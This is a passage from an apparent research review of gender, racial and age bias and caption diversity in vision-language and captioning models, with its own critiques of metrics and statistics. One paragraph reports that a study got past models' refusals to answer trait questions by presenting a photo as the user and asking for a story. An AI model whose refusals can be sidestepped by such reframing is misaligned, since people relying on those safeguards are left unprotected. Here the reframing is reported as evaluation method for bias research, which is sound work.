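| Two of the same gender | 93% | +6 | 97% | −7 |
| Two of different genders | 60% | +9 | 48% | −47 |

BLIP-2 and GIT, another captioning model, are accurate except when a picture shows both a man and a woman and the model has to identify which is the doctor and which is the patient. BLIP-2's accuracy then falls to 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and GIT's falls to 48%.

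GIT's average of 48% and gap of 47 points mean that it was right for about 72% of the women and 25% of the men. It must therefore have preferred "her" in nearly three-quarters of these pictures, so it wasn't guessing randomly. BLIP-2 leaned slightly towards "his".

BLIP-2 was also more accurate for men in occupations with few women in the US, such as engineering, and more accurate for women in occupations with many. Each occupation has at most 15 pictures per gender, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any one job.

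Xiang and colleagues found in 2026 that the problem persists in newer models. But these tests don't allow a neutral answer, so they probably overstate how often the problem would appear in ordinary captions.

### Choosing a stereotyped caption

Zhou, Lai and Jiang (2022), in *VLStereoSet*, tested a wider range of stereotypes, about gender, profession, race and religion. Each of their 1,028 pictures comes with three captions, and the model chooses the best match. For a picture of an aggressive girl, for instance, the options might be "My sister is caring", "My sister is rude" and the meaningless "My sister is hi". Among pictures that contradict a stereotype, the bias score is the share for which the model still chooses the stereotyped caption.

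This tests how a model selects captions, and a model writing its own might never call anyone caring or rude. The study also includes none of the four main models. The closest is ALBEF, whose training methods BLIP adopted. ALBEF chose the stereotyped caption for 32% of these pictures, and CLIP did so for 46%, the highest of the six models tested.

ALBEF's score was 38% for gender, 35% for profession, 28% for race and 29% for religion, though the religion category has only seven pictures that contradict a stereotype.

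Zhou and colleagues compare the scores with the 33% expected from a random choice among three captions. That baseline is too low for a model that recognises the meaningless caption, because a random choice between the other two would give 50%. Some errors may be unrelated to stereotypes, since it is hard to tell from a photograph whether someone is thoughtful. A better test would check whether models make fewer mistakes when the picture agrees with the stereotype.

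For gender, the researchers did look for the source of the errors in CLIP and ALBEF. When they replaced "sister" with "sibling", the stereotyped caption usually became less likely, which suggests that the gender word contributed to the errors. However, they used only pictures where the model had already chosen the stereotype, so any change could be expected to lower the probability somewhat.

### Race and age in text from newer models

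In *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and three other models to describe 700 photographs, ten for each combination of two genders, five racial groups and seven occupations. Each model wrote 16 descriptions per picture, and the researchers looked for words that were unusually common for one group.

"Black" and "Asian" were typical of descriptions of those groups, but the models used "white" much less for white people. COCO's caption writers showed the same pattern, but OSCAR did not. "Muslim" appeared only in descriptions of Middle Eastern people. Some models also used "doctor" more for men and "nurse" more for women, even though the set contains equal numbers of male and female doctors and nurses.

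Other words on the lists may be accurate. "Hijab" is typical of women for all six models, as expected if some of the women wear one. Because there are ten pictures per combination, a single picture can also put a word on a list. For example, Gemini's words for Black people include "embiid", apparently from a picture of the basketball player Joel Embiid.

Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Ask Me Again Differently*, tested BLIP-2 and four newer models on 5,010 photographs of faces. They asked the models whether each person had traits such as honesty or cruelty, using five phrasings for each of 100 traits, and recorded the probability of "yes". BLIP-2's bias score was 99.75 out of 100, and the newer models scored between 98 and 100.

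These scores are a poor measure of the size of the bias, because they count the traits that show a statistically significant difference between groups. With thousands of pictures, even a tiny difference can be significant. A trait counts if even one of its five phrasings gives a significant difference, so an unbiased model could score up to about 23 by chance if the phrasings gave independent results.

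BLIP-2's answers by age also suggest that it tends to say "yes" more for some groups, whether the trait is positive or negative. For people in their forties, its probability of "yes" was above average for 94% of the positive traits and all the negative ones. For people in their sixties, it was not above average for any trait. This is still unequal treatment, but it doesn't show that BLIP-2 associates one age group with good traits and another with bad ones.

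Few studies look at race and gender together. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) tested five open models by having them predict people's occupations from pictures and explain their predictions. Both the predictions and the explanations showed biases that depended on the combination of race and gender.

In all these tests, clothes and backgrounds can differ between groups along with race. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) reduced this problem by editing only the faces in real photographs. Five models still treated groups differently, but the direction and size of the differences varied with the task. The edits sometimes changed a person's apparent age, expression or hair too, so race and gender may not explain all the remaining differences.

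Many current models refuse to answer questions about a person's traits, which makes bias tests that use such questions harder to run. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused between 81% and 100% of the questions in four earlier tests. When they instead attached a photograph as if it showed the user and asked for a story about an imaginary person, none of the models they checked refused.

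All 20 models wrote stories that varied with the user's apparent gender and race. Health workers appeared more often in stories for Black users, and lawyers in stories for white users. GPT-5 had the lowest racial bias score, at 16.8 out of 100, while the open models ranged from 21.9 to 27.8. Random variation between stories also raises these scores, so even an unbiased model would probably score above zero. Models with more gender bias in their stories also tended to have more racial bias (a correlation of 0.49), but story scores were only weakly related to bias in the study's other two tasks, explaining terms and answering exam questions. A model's story score may therefore be a poor guide to bias in its captions.

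## How varied are the captions these models write?

Where researchers have measured them, these captions are much less varied than human ones. ViLBERT's captions for COCO's 5,000 test pictures use about a quarter as many different words as a set of human captions with one for each picture. When BLIP or BLIP-2 writes five captions for the same picture, those captions repeat far more phrases than five human captions do. There seem to be no published figures for OSCAR.

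### Scoring two small sets of captions

These invented captions all describe the photograph of the person with the umbrella:

| Set A | Set B |
|---|---|
| a person holding an umbrella | a person holding an umbrella |
| a person holding an umbrella | someone crossing a wet street |
| a person with an umbrella | a bicycle beside the road |

Shetty, Rohrbach and colleagues (2017), in *Speaking the Same Language*, define four measures that later studies also use:

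- Vocabulary size is the number of different words. Set A has 6 and set B has 13.
- Div-1 is the number of different words divided by the number of all words. This gives 6/15 = 0.40 for set A and 13/15 = 0.87 for set B.
- Div-2 is the number of different pairs of neighbouring words, again divided by the number of all words. This gives 6/15 = 0.40 and 12/15 = 0.80.
- mBLEU is the average BLEU score of each caption when the other captions serve as its references, so a lower value means more variety. If we count only single words, the captions in set A score 1, 1 and 0.8, an average of 0.93. Those in set B share only the word "a" and average 0.20. Papers usually report mBLEU-4, which also counts runs of two to four words.

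Researchers usually count vocabulary across a whole test set, which shows how much the wording varies from picture to picture. They usually apply the other three measures to several captions of the same picture. None of the four measures reflects how much descriptive detail a caption gives. For example, every caption in sets A and B names two things.

mBLEU can miss differences because it pools the other captions. Wang and Chan give the example of three captions, "zebras grazing grass", "grazing grass" and "zebras grazing". Every phrase in one of them also occurs in another, so mBLEU is 1.0, the same as for three identical captions.

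Their alternative, Self-CIDEr, compares the captions in pairs. For m captions, it puts the CIDEr similarity of each pair, on a scale from 0 to 1, into a table with m rows and m columns. If λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of this table and λᵢ stands for each eigenvalue in turn, then

r = √λ₁ / Σ √λᵢ

Self-CIDEr = −log_m r

The score is 0 when the captions are identical, because only one eigenvalue is above zero and r is 1. It is 1 when the captions have nothing in common, because all m eigenvalues are equal. For two captions with a similarity of 0.6, the eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, r is 0.67 and the score is 0.58.

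Wang and Chan designed Self-CIDEr to capture differences in meaning, but it relies on CIDEr, which compares words. In one of their examples, "a group of people" playing football becomes "a couple of boys" playing soccer, and the similarity drops to 0.26. Changing the activity to watching TV gives a similarity of 0.07. Self-CIDEr therefore counts swapping synonyms as considerable variety. On 100 pictures, it agreed with people's ratings of diversity slightly better than mBLEU did (a correlation of 0.62 against 0.59).

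### How length and sample size change the scores

Vocabulary grows with the number of captions, so a vocabulary figure is meaningful only alongside that number. Shetty and colleagues counted 3,347 different words when they used one human caption per COCO test picture and 7,253 when they used all five.

Div-1 falls as the amount of text grows, because words such as "a" and "on" repeat. Shetty and colleagues report an average Div-1 of 0.53 for all five human captions of a picture. In *From Show to Tell*, VinVL has a Div-1 of 0.023. That figure matches VinVL's vocabulary size divided by the total number of words in its 5,000 captions, so it doesn't measure variety among captions of one picture.

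The highest possible Div-2 score depends on caption length. A five-word caption contains four pairs of neighbouring words, so set B's 0.80 is the maximum for captions of that length. For ten-word captions the maximum is 0.90.

MTLD, the Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity, is meant to be unaffected by text length. It is the average number of words it takes for the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words) to fall below a threshold, usually 0.72. If we read each set as one text, the ratio falls below 0.72 at the seventh word in set A (5/7 = 0.71) and never falls below it in set B.

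*CANVAS* (2026), a study of artwork descriptions, used MTLD and an average type-token ratio over a moving window of 25 words. Both depend less on text length than a plain type-token ratio does. However, a COCO caption has only about ten words, so its type-token ratio often stays above MTLD's threshold to the end. Researchers who calculate MTLD for each caption separately then have to extrapolate the score, and longer captions can score higher just because they are longer.

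### Why captioners repeat common phrases

In 2017, Shetty and colleagues showed four different skiing pictures to a standard captioner, and it wrote "a man riding skis down a snow covered slope" for all of them. Across the test set, the captioner overused phrases that were common in the training captions and underused rare ones, compared with people.

Beam search is one cause because, like greedy decoding, it turns a mild preference into a fixed choice. If one person in five would caption the umbrella photograph "a person holding an umbrella" and the others would each write something different, beam search would normally return that caption every time.

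Random sampling avoids this but introduces errors. When Wang and Chan sampled words from captioners trained only on likelihood, the captions were about as varied as human ones but much less accurate. Likelihood training doesn't by itself remove variety, but it provides few examples of rare phrases, so the model is less able to match them to the right pictures.

Shetty and colleagues tried to increase variety with adversarial training. A second network takes a picture with five captions and predicts whether people or the model wrote them, and the captioner is trained to make that prediction wrong. Because the second network receives five captions together, it can detect when they are too similar. The captioner's vocabulary was 1,810 words with this setup, compared with 812 when the second network received only one caption at a time.

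Their final model compares with the standard captioner as follows:

| Captions | Different words, one caption per picture | Different words, five per picture | Div-2 | mBLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, beam search | 756 | 1,085 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Standard, sampling | 839 | 1,460 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Adversarial, beam search | 1,508 | 2,176 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Adversarial, sampling | 1,616 | 2,671 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
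| Human | 3,347 | 7,253 | 0.74 | 0.20 |

Adversarial training doubled the beam-search vocabulary, so decoding is not the only cause of repetition. It also lowered the score on METEOR, another measure of agreement with human captions, from 0.272 to 0.239. But human judges preferred the adversarial caption for 36.9% of the pictures and the standard one for 34.8%, so METEOR had given lower scores to less common wording that people found equally good.

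Training a model directly on CIDEr strengthens the effect, because the model gets the highest average reward by giving all its probability to the caption with the highest expected score. Wang and Chan found that this training sharply reduced a model's vocabulary, and that ten captions sampled for one picture were nearly always the same. Combining the CIDEr reward with the likelihood loss restored much of the variety. The OSCAR, BLIP and BLIP-2 models in Sabir and Padró's comparison had no CIDEr stage, so this cause doesn't apply to their captions.

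The training captions are repetitive too. In *What's in a Caption?*, Chan, Myers and colleagues (2022) found that just 824 of the 35,341 distinct words in COCO's captions account for 90% of all the words used. They also estimated that a ten-word caption has about 3.5 points where the earlier words don't determine the next one, which they consider surprisingly few. But the figure for Wikipedia text was 3.7, so this doesn't show that captions are unusually predictable. Both numbers are probably low because most sentence beginnings of a few words occur only once in a dataset, and so have only one continuation.

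Chan and colleagues' evidence on scoring is more convincing. Two video captioning systems scored higher when trained on fewer captions per video. Chan and colleagues also calculated that fewer than 200 training captions, each assigned to the most suitable videos, could match the best system's BLEU-4 score on MSR-VTT, a set of short videos. A real system couldn't assign captions this way, because the assignment used the reference captions, but the result shows that a small set of generic sentences can score well.

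### ViLBERT captions before and after re-ranking

ViLBERT has the most detailed figures of the four models, though the system that generated its captions is unknown. Two 2022 studies re-ranked 20 candidate captions for each picture, replacing the top beam-search caption with the one that best matched the objects detected in the picture. One, by Sabir and colleagues, used the belief-revision formula that later became part of the Gender Score. The other, by Sabir, combined a comparison of whole sentences with a comparison of single words.

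| Captions | Different words | Type-token ratio | MTLD | Self-CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT, beam search | 894 | 0.87 | 17.28 | 0.661 |
| Re-ranked, Sabir and colleagues | 892 | 0.87 | 17.70 | 0.661 |
| Re-ranked, Sabir | 953 | 0.85 | n/a | n/a |
| Human | 3,425 | 0.90 | 19.56 | n/a |

Sabir and colleagues conclude that their re-ranker selects captions with higher lexical diversity, but the evidence is weak. The vocabulary shrank by two words, and Div-1 (0.38) and Div-2 (0.44) stayed the same. MTLD rose by 2%, while the average caption grew from 10.5 to 10.8 words.

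The greater length may explain the higher MTLD. Three other re-rankers in the same study chose shorter captions of about 9.2 words. Their MTLD fell to 15.7–15.9, although their vocabularies grew to 911–935 words. Vocabulary and MTLD therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which re-ranker adds variety.

Re-ranking sometimes made individual captions more specific. For one picture, it replaced "a group of men on a field playing baseball" with a caption that mentions a batter, a catcher and an umpire. But re-ranking can only choose from the candidates that beam search produces, and the top five were nearly identical, with an mBLEU of 0.90. Sabir's method increased the vocabulary by 7%, which still left it far below that of human captions.

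### Figures for OSCAR, BLIP and BLIP-2

Some vocabulary counts from different studies are comparable because they cover the same 5,000 COCO test pictures, with one caption each. The two counts for human-written captions, 3,347 and 3,425, differ by only 2%, so differences in how the studies count words probably matter little.

| Captions | Different words |
|---|---|
| Shetty and colleagues' standard captioner, beam search | 756 |
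| ViLBERT, unknown generator | 894 |
| VLP | 898 |
| VinVL | 1,125 |
| Human | 3,347 to 3,425 |
| OSCAR, BLIP, BLIP-2 | no figure found |

Hirota and colleagues plotted OSCAR's vocabulary size against LIC, but the number itself seems to be unpublished. The closest substitute is VinVL, OSCAR's successor. VinVL's CIDEr of 140.9 suggests that it was trained to optimize CIDEr, unlike the version of OSCAR in the bias comparison, so OSCAR's vocabulary could be quite different. About 78% of VinVL's captions did not occur in the training set, even though VinVL used only a third of the words people use.

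For BLIP and BLIP-2, the best evidence is about captions of the same picture. Waheed and An (2025), in *Image Embedding Sampling Method for Diverse Captioning*, compared five captions per picture on the COCO test set:

| Captions | mBLEU-4 | Div-2 |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP, without nucleus sampling | 1.000 | 0.179 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.712 | 0.345 |
| BLIP, nucleus sampling | 0.658 | 0.387 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 0.180 | 0.658 |
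| Human | 0.043 | 0.748 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion parameters | 0.046 | 0.787 |
| Captions of five unrelated pictures | 0.001 | 0.868 |

Without sampling, BLIP wrote the same caption five times. Its Div-2 score of 0.179 is what five copies of a nine- or ten-word caption would produce. With nucleus sampling, its score is still about half that of human captions.

BLIP-2's captions were slightly less varied than those BLIP produced with sampling, and the order was the same on two other sets of pictures. Waheed and An don't specify how they decoded BLIP-2's captions, so the small difference may not come from the model itself. Their scores also can't be combined with those of Shetty and colleagues, because the two studies report different mBLEU-4 values for the human captions of the COCO test pictures (0.043 and 0.20), although their Div-2 values agree (0.75 and 0.74).

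LLaVA had an advantage because it generated all five captions in response to one prompt, so it could avoid repeating earlier ones. Greater variety isn't always better, since the captions of unrelated pictures have the highest Div-2 in the table.

Waheed and An also got more varied captions from BLIP without retraining it. They used a segmentation model to divide each picture into regions, which BLIP captioned separately. Div-2 rose to 0.735, close to the human score, but the captions matched the pictures slightly less well (CLIPScore fell from 30.3 to 29.1). BLIP can therefore produce varied phrases when given different parts of a picture, even though it repeats itself when given the whole picture.

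Fine-tuning can reduce how much a model's captions vary across many pictures. Nguyen and colleagues found that BLIP-2 produced 28% fewer distinct three-word sequences after fine-tuning. CoCa, another captioner in their study, produced 59% fewer after fine-tuning on COCO.

Even before fine-tuning, BLIP-2 produced less varied captions than the original web text, and the gap in distinct nouns and three-word sequences widened as the sample grew. Some of the web text's variety is of little use for describing pictures, such as place names in other languages and the message "Image Not Found".

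### Newer models and recaptioned datasets

Newer models write longer captions for training datasets, and Singla and colleagues compared the nouns in four such datasets in 2024:

| Dataset | Captioner | Captions | All nouns | Different nouns | Nouns used more than ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaVA | GPT-4V | 0.68 million | 23 million | 121,000 | 18,000 |
| ShareGPT4V | several | 1.34 million | 49 million | 66,000 | 13,000 |
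| SAM-LLaVA | LLaVA-1.0 | 11.5 million | 328 million | 124,000 | 23,000 |
| PixelProse | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.4 million | 358 million | 490,000 | 49,000 |

PixelProse has the largest noun vocabulary, but it also has the most text. The fairest comparison is with SAM-LLaVA, which contains almost as many nouns in total. PixelProse still has about twice as many different nouns that occur more than ten times, so the amount of text explains little of that difference. ALLaVA has nearly as many different nouns as SAM-LLaVA in one-fourteenth of the text.

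The captioning model is only one possible reason the captions differ in variety. The datasets also use different pictures, and PixelProse used five prompts, some of which included the original web text. Its captions also quote text in the pictures. Names and quoted text probably make up many of the 441,000 nouns that appear ten times or fewer.

There is less evidence on how current models caption ordinary photographs. *CaptionSmiths* (2025) presents a captioner with adjustable settings, including one for how descriptive a caption should be. Its captions for COCO's validation images had a higher ratio of distinct words to total words than those from the captioners it was compared with. This ratio falls as the amount of text grows, so caption length could explain part of the difference.

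*VEGAS* (2026) compared Gemini's captions with several human captions for each of 332 video clips. It represented each caption as a point, with similar meanings close together. Two human captions of the same clip were 1.53 apart on average, while a Gemini caption was 0.48 from the centre of the human ones. Gemini tends to write what the average person would. These distances don't measure how much Gemini's captions would vary if it described the same clip several times.

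## Do more varied captions show less gender skew?

No study has shown that more varied captions have less gender skew. Two studies led by Yusuke Hirota come closest to testing this, and their results conflict. In the 2022 study, captioners with larger vocabularies tended to have a lower LIC, meaning their captions revealed less about gender relative to human captions, but in the 2024 study, versions of BLIP with larger vocabularies had a much higher LIC. The 2022 link is so weak that it could easily be due to chance. In 2024, the captions also became longer and named more objects, so vocabulary alone may not explain the higher LIC. Neither study compares vocabulary with gender skew itself, the share of man-words among gendered captions. The decoding rule should affect both variety and skew, but there seem to be no published tests of this on captions.

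### Vocabulary and LIC in nine captioners

In the 2022 study, Hirota and colleagues plotted the LIC of nine captioners against the number of different words each used. LIC tended to fall as vocabulary grew, and they concluded that varied wording is important for suppressing gender bias.

The line through the nine points has an R² of 0.153, so vocabulary accounts for about 15% of the differences in LIC. The correlation r is −√0.153, or −0.39. The usual test for whether a correlation differs from zero is

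t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²) = −0.39 × √7 / √0.847 = −1.12

If vocabulary and LIC were unrelated, nine captioners would give a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.84 to 0.37, so the data are compatible with a strong negative link, no link or a modest positive one. With nine points, R² would have to reach 0.44 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Three of the captioners (NIC, NIC+ and NIC+Equalizer) are also versions of the same model, so they provide less independent evidence than nine separate models would.

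A single captioner can greatly change such a result. The study also plots LIC against BLEU-4 and reports an R² of 0.156, this time with LIC rising as BLEU-4 rises. NIC+Equalizer is an outlier in both plots. Without it, the R² for BLEU-4 rises to 0.56, but if we leave out NIC as well, it drops to 0.20. We can't repeat this check for vocabulary because the study shows vocabulary sizes only as points on a graph.

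Vocabulary alignment could also produce a link between vocabulary size and LIC. This step hides words in the human captions that the model never uses. If the model has a small vocabulary, the step removes more gender clues from the human captions, so their score falls and the model's LIC rises, even if the model's own captions reveal no more about gender.

Results from Nair and colleagues suggest that human captions generally get a higher bias score when they keep more of their original wording. They aligned the same human captions with the vocabularies of 13 captioners, and the bias score ranged from 0.54 to 0.85. Its correlation with the amount of wording kept was 0.69, but this drops to 0.24 without three newer models that were not trained on COCO.

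The effect must have been small in the 2022 study. The score for the human captions varied by only 1.9 points between captioners, while LIC varied by 8.1, so most of the differences in LIC came from the models' captions.

### BLIP trained on plain and enriched captions

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024), in *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, looked at what happens when a language model makes captions more detailed. They compared four sets of captions for COCO's training pictures:

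- COCO's own captions, written by people.
- ShareGPT4V, in which a version of GPT-4 that can process images describes each picture at length.
- FuseCap, in which object detectors and other vision models collect details, and ChatGPT merges them with the original caption.
- CapsFusion, in which BLIP writes a caption and ChatGPT merges it with the original one.

They then fine-tuned a pretrained BLIP on each set for five epochs, and had the four resulting models caption COCO's validation pictures.

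The study measures descriptive detail by recall, the average share of a picture's objects that the caption names. Recall disparity is the absolute difference in each object's recall between pictures of men and pictures of women, averaged across objects. The last two columns show the share of mentioned objects that are invented (hallucinations) and the share of captions that mention at least one invented object.

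| Captions | Recall, % | LIC | Gender error, % | Recall disparity | Average length | Different words | Invented objects, % | Captions with an invented object, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training captions** | | | | | | | | |
| COCO | 42.6 | 0 | 0 | 7.0 | 11.3 | 12,834 | 0 | 0 |
| ShareGPT4V | 61.7 | 17.4 | 2.5 | 24.9 | 166.1 | 25,349 | 5.7 | 20.7 |
| FuseCap | 59.4 | 14.3 | 3.2 | 9.9 | 39.8 | 25,892 | 4.0 | 9.2 |
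| CapsFusion | 44.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 7.6 | 16.9 | 13,158 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| **BLIP's captions after training on** | | | | | | | | |
| COCO | 45.7 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 7.8 | 10.9 | 3,312 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| ShareGPT4V | 56.3 | 14.3 | 3.4 | 30.5 | 153.8 | 9,573 | 6.9 | 21.5 |
| FuseCap | 56.9 | 17.3 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 42.0 | 6,341 | 6.3 | 13.2 |
| CapsFusion | 48.0 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 15.3 | 3,385 | 4.4 | 7.2 |

The LIC of 0 for COCO's human captions is built in, because LIC compares each set with those same captions.

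Training on ShareGPT4V or FuseCap roughly tripled BLIP's LIC. It also increased gender errors, though only from 3.1% to 3.4% for ShareGPT4V. Hirota and colleagues conclude that more descriptive captions carry more gender bias, and that models trained on them usually amplify it. With ShareGPT4V, however, LIC was lower in BLIP's captions (14.3) than in the training captions (17.4). The two halves of the table cover different pictures, so small differences between them mean little.

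Recall disparity doesn't always follow stereotypes. COCO's captions mention handbags about equally often for men and women pictured with one. ShareGPT4V's mention them much more often for men, perhaps because a handbag is more noticeable on a man.

Among the four BLIP models, recall is the best of the three predictors of LIC, with an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.61 for vocabulary and 0.33 for length. With only four points, a correlation as strong as vocabulary's would occur by chance 22% of the time, compared with 1.5% for recall's. The evidence for recall is still weaker than its R² suggests, because the models form two pairs. COCO and CapsFusion are low on both recall and LIC, and ShareGPT4V and FuseCap are high on both. Anything else that separates the pairs would also fit well.

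The larger vocabularies don't necessarily mean more varied wording, because longer captions contain more text. As a rule of thumb, the number of different words grows with the square root of the amount of text. BLIP's captions are 3.9 times as long after training on FuseCap as after training on COCO, so we would expect about 2.0 times as many different words, and there are 1.9 times as many. After training on ShareGPT4V, the captions are 14 times as long as after COCO, so we would expect 3.8 times as many different words, and there are 2.9 times as many. Length alone could therefore explain the whole increase in vocabulary.

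### Longer captions contain more clues

The simplest explanation for the higher LIC is that a detailed caption gives the gender classifier more to work with. Suppose that each clue in a caption, such as an umbrella or a handbag, points to the right gender 60% of the time, independently of the others. If there are equal numbers of men and women and the classifier goes with the majority of clues, its accuracy rises with their number:

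| Clues in the caption | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 9 | 73% |

A model that names more of the objects in a picture can include more gender clues in its caption, even if no single clue is more stereotyped and every word is accurate. The 2025 study of benchmarks found that real pictures contain such clues.

LIC subtracts the score for human captions, which here are COCO's short ones. A 154-word caption is compared with an 11-word one, so part of the "amplification" is the difference in detail. Whether this counts as bias depends on the captions' purpose. It does if descriptions of men and women should be indistinguishable, but someone who relies on captions to know what is in a picture would probably want the handbag mentioned.

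Caption length alone doesn't explain the results. The model trained on ShareGPT4V writes captions almost four times as long as the one trained on FuseCap, yet its LIC is three points lower. The two models' recall is nearly identical, which fits the idea that clues come from what a caption mentions rather than from its length. Much of ShareGPT4V's extra text describes atmosphere, such as a tablecloth adding "a touch of homeliness". The classifier may also have more trouble finding clues in very long captions.

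### Does the language model add stereotypes?

Hirota and colleagues suggest a different cause: the language models that enrich the captions have their own gender biases, and nobody checks what they add. The study's examples show that the additions can be wrong. In one, the human caption mentions only a woman eating dinner, and FuseCap adds a smiling man who isn't there. In another, a snowboarder of unstated gender becomes "a young man" on a skateboard.

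These mistakes count towards gender error and hallucination, but they affect LIC only indirectly, because the procedure masks the gender words. To raise LIC, the language model would have to add other content that fits the person's gender, such as a tie for a man who isn't wearing one. The study doesn't test whether the invented objects follow this pattern.

Invented objects are also fairly rare. In captions from the model trained on ShareGPT4V, 93% of the mentioned objects are in the picture. This count covers only COCO's 80 object types, so it misses invented clothes, moods and relationships, which could be more stereotyped.

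CapsFusion helps separate the two explanations. ChatGPT rewrote its captions too, but they are only slightly longer than COCO's and name few additional objects. BLIP's LIC after training on them was 6.3, compared with 5.5 for COCO, so having a language model rewrite the captions isn't enough to raise LIC much. But ChatGPT also had less room to add details, so stereotyped additions could still raise LIC in longer captions.

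A direct test would be to remove from the enriched captions every detail that isn't visible in the image, then calculate LIC again. If the score stayed high, accurate detail would be the main cause, but if it fell sharply, the main cause would be the details that were removed.

### Detail and variety can change separately

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because they varied different things. All nine captioners in the 2022 study learned from COCO's short captions, so they differed in how many different words they used but probably less in how much of a picture they described. In the 2024 study, enriching the captions increased both detail and vocabulary.

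Varied wording and added detail should affect LIC differently. A captioner that sometimes writes "someone sheltering under a parasol" instead of "a person holding an umbrella" adds variety but hardly any new clues to gender. One that uses a fixed template to produce captions such as "a person with an umbrella, a handbag and a red coat" is repetitive but gives the classifier three clues.

Variety could even make gender harder to guess. If a model uses "parasol" as often for men as for women, the classifier has to learn from more words, each with fewer examples, so it would perform worse although the captions contain the same information. A lower LIC in a model with a large vocabulary could therefore reflect a harder task for the classifier rather than less bias. To separate the two, researchers could have a language model paraphrase captions without adding or removing objects, and measure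 LIC before and after.

### Five newer models

In *LOTUS*, Hirota, Li and colleagues (2025) tested detail and bias again with five newer models, and the result seems to reverse the 2024 finding. They asked each model to describe COCO pictures in detail. Their descriptiveness score combines how well CLIP can find the right picture from the caption with how many of the nouns and verbs in human descriptions the caption covers. For gender bias, they compared captions of men and women on 12 measures of quality, such as accuracy and invented objects. A higher gender bias score means smaller gaps between the two groups.

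The table also shows how often captions used a word for the correct gender, and how often they used a racial term.

| Model | Descriptiveness | Gender score (higher means smaller gaps) | Gender named, women | Gender named, men | Racial term, darker skin | Racial term, lighter skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 68.0% | 71.2% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.40 | 0.40 | 75.3% | 78.7% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
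| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 74.0% | 80.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 77.9% | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 1.00 | 0.63 | 41.0% | 40.7% | 7.0% | 2.9% |

The more descriptive models tended to have smaller gender gaps (a correlation of 0.74) but larger gaps by skin tone (0.65). The gender result depends entirely on Qwen2-VL, which is the most descriptive and has the smallest gender gap. Among the other four models, the correlation is −0.71, so the more descriptive ones tended to have larger gender gaps. None of these correlations is reliable with so few models.

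Qwen2-VL is by far the most descriptive of the five models, but it names the person's gender in only 41% of captions, compared with 68% to 82% for the others. This doesn't support the researchers' suggestion that descriptive models mention gender for everyone, which would narrow the difference between men and women. Qwen2-VL treats men and women alike in this respect because it often leaves out the gender of both.

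These figures also allow a rough estimate of gender skew. The test pictures show equal numbers of men and women, so an unskewed model would use man-words in half of its gendered captions. If we ignore captions with the wrong gender, the share is 50% for Qwen2-VL, 52% for LLaVA-1.5 and about 51% for the other three. The least and most descriptive models differ by only two percentage points.

*LOTUS* doesn't use LIC, so it can't show whether the 2024 result holds for newer models. A model can describe men and women equally well while mentioning very different things about them. But the study's reference texts would allow a fairer version of the 2024 test. They come from Localized Narratives, a set of detailed descriptions that people gave of the same pictures. Calculating LIC against these instead of COCO's short captions would show whether the models' captions reveal more about gender than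 human descriptions with a similar level of detail.

### What sampling does to unclear pictures

Decoding links variety and gender skew more directly. Suppose a captioner is given 1,000 pictures in which the person's gender is unclear, and 70% of them show men. It can't tell the pictures apart, so for each one it gives "man" a probability of 0.7 and "woman" 0.3, and it always uses one of the two words.

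If the model always chooses the likelier word, it writes "man" 1,000 times, which is right for the 700 men and wrong for all 300 women. If it samples according to the probabilities, it writes "man" about 700 times but assigns the word to pictures at random. It then mislabels about 70% of the 300 women as men (210 errors) and about 30% of the 700 men as women (another 210).

| Decoding | "man" written | Women called men | Men called women | All errors | Gender skew |
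|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likelier word | 1,000 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 100% |
| Sampling | 700 | 210 | 210 | 420 | 70% |

Sampling makes the gender skew in the captions match the skew in the pictures, but it produces 40% more errors than always choosing the likelier word. In general, if p is the share of the more common gender, always choosing the likelier word gives an error rate of 1 − p, while sampling gives 2p(1 − p). Sampling therefore makes more errors whenever p is between one half and 1.

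Sampling spreads the errors more evenly. The fixed choice is wrong about every woman and no men, while sampling is wrong about 70% of the women and 30% of the men. Which is better depends on whether the total number of errors or who they affect matters more.

Most test pictures are clearer than this, so the effect on a whole test set is smaller. If we add 4,000 clear pictures, also 70% men, and the model captions them all correctly, the overall skew is 76% with the fixed choice and 70% with sampling. That six-point difference would still be twice the largest gap between the four main models in Sabir and Padró's counts.

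Nucleus sampling doesn't always reduce gender skew. If the threshold is 0.6, the probability of "man" alone reaches it, so the model never writes "woman". If the threshold is 0.9, both words remain available, and the result is the same as with full sampling.

### Tests of decoding in translation and text generation

The closest real test is *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020), which compared beam search with sampling for German-to-English translation. Where the human translation had "she", the sampled translation also had it 35% of the time, but the beam-search translation only 4% of the time. For "her", the figures were 33% and 2%. Beam search often replaced these words with male pronouns and never did the reverse, just as the fixed choice above makes mistakes in only one direction.

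The size of this difference is misleading because the beam-search model was trained far less than the sampling model. Beam search produces much better BLEU scores, so the researchers stopped training that model after a third of an epoch to match the score of the fully trained sampling model. A barely trained model could easily do worse on less common words such as "she" with any decoding method.

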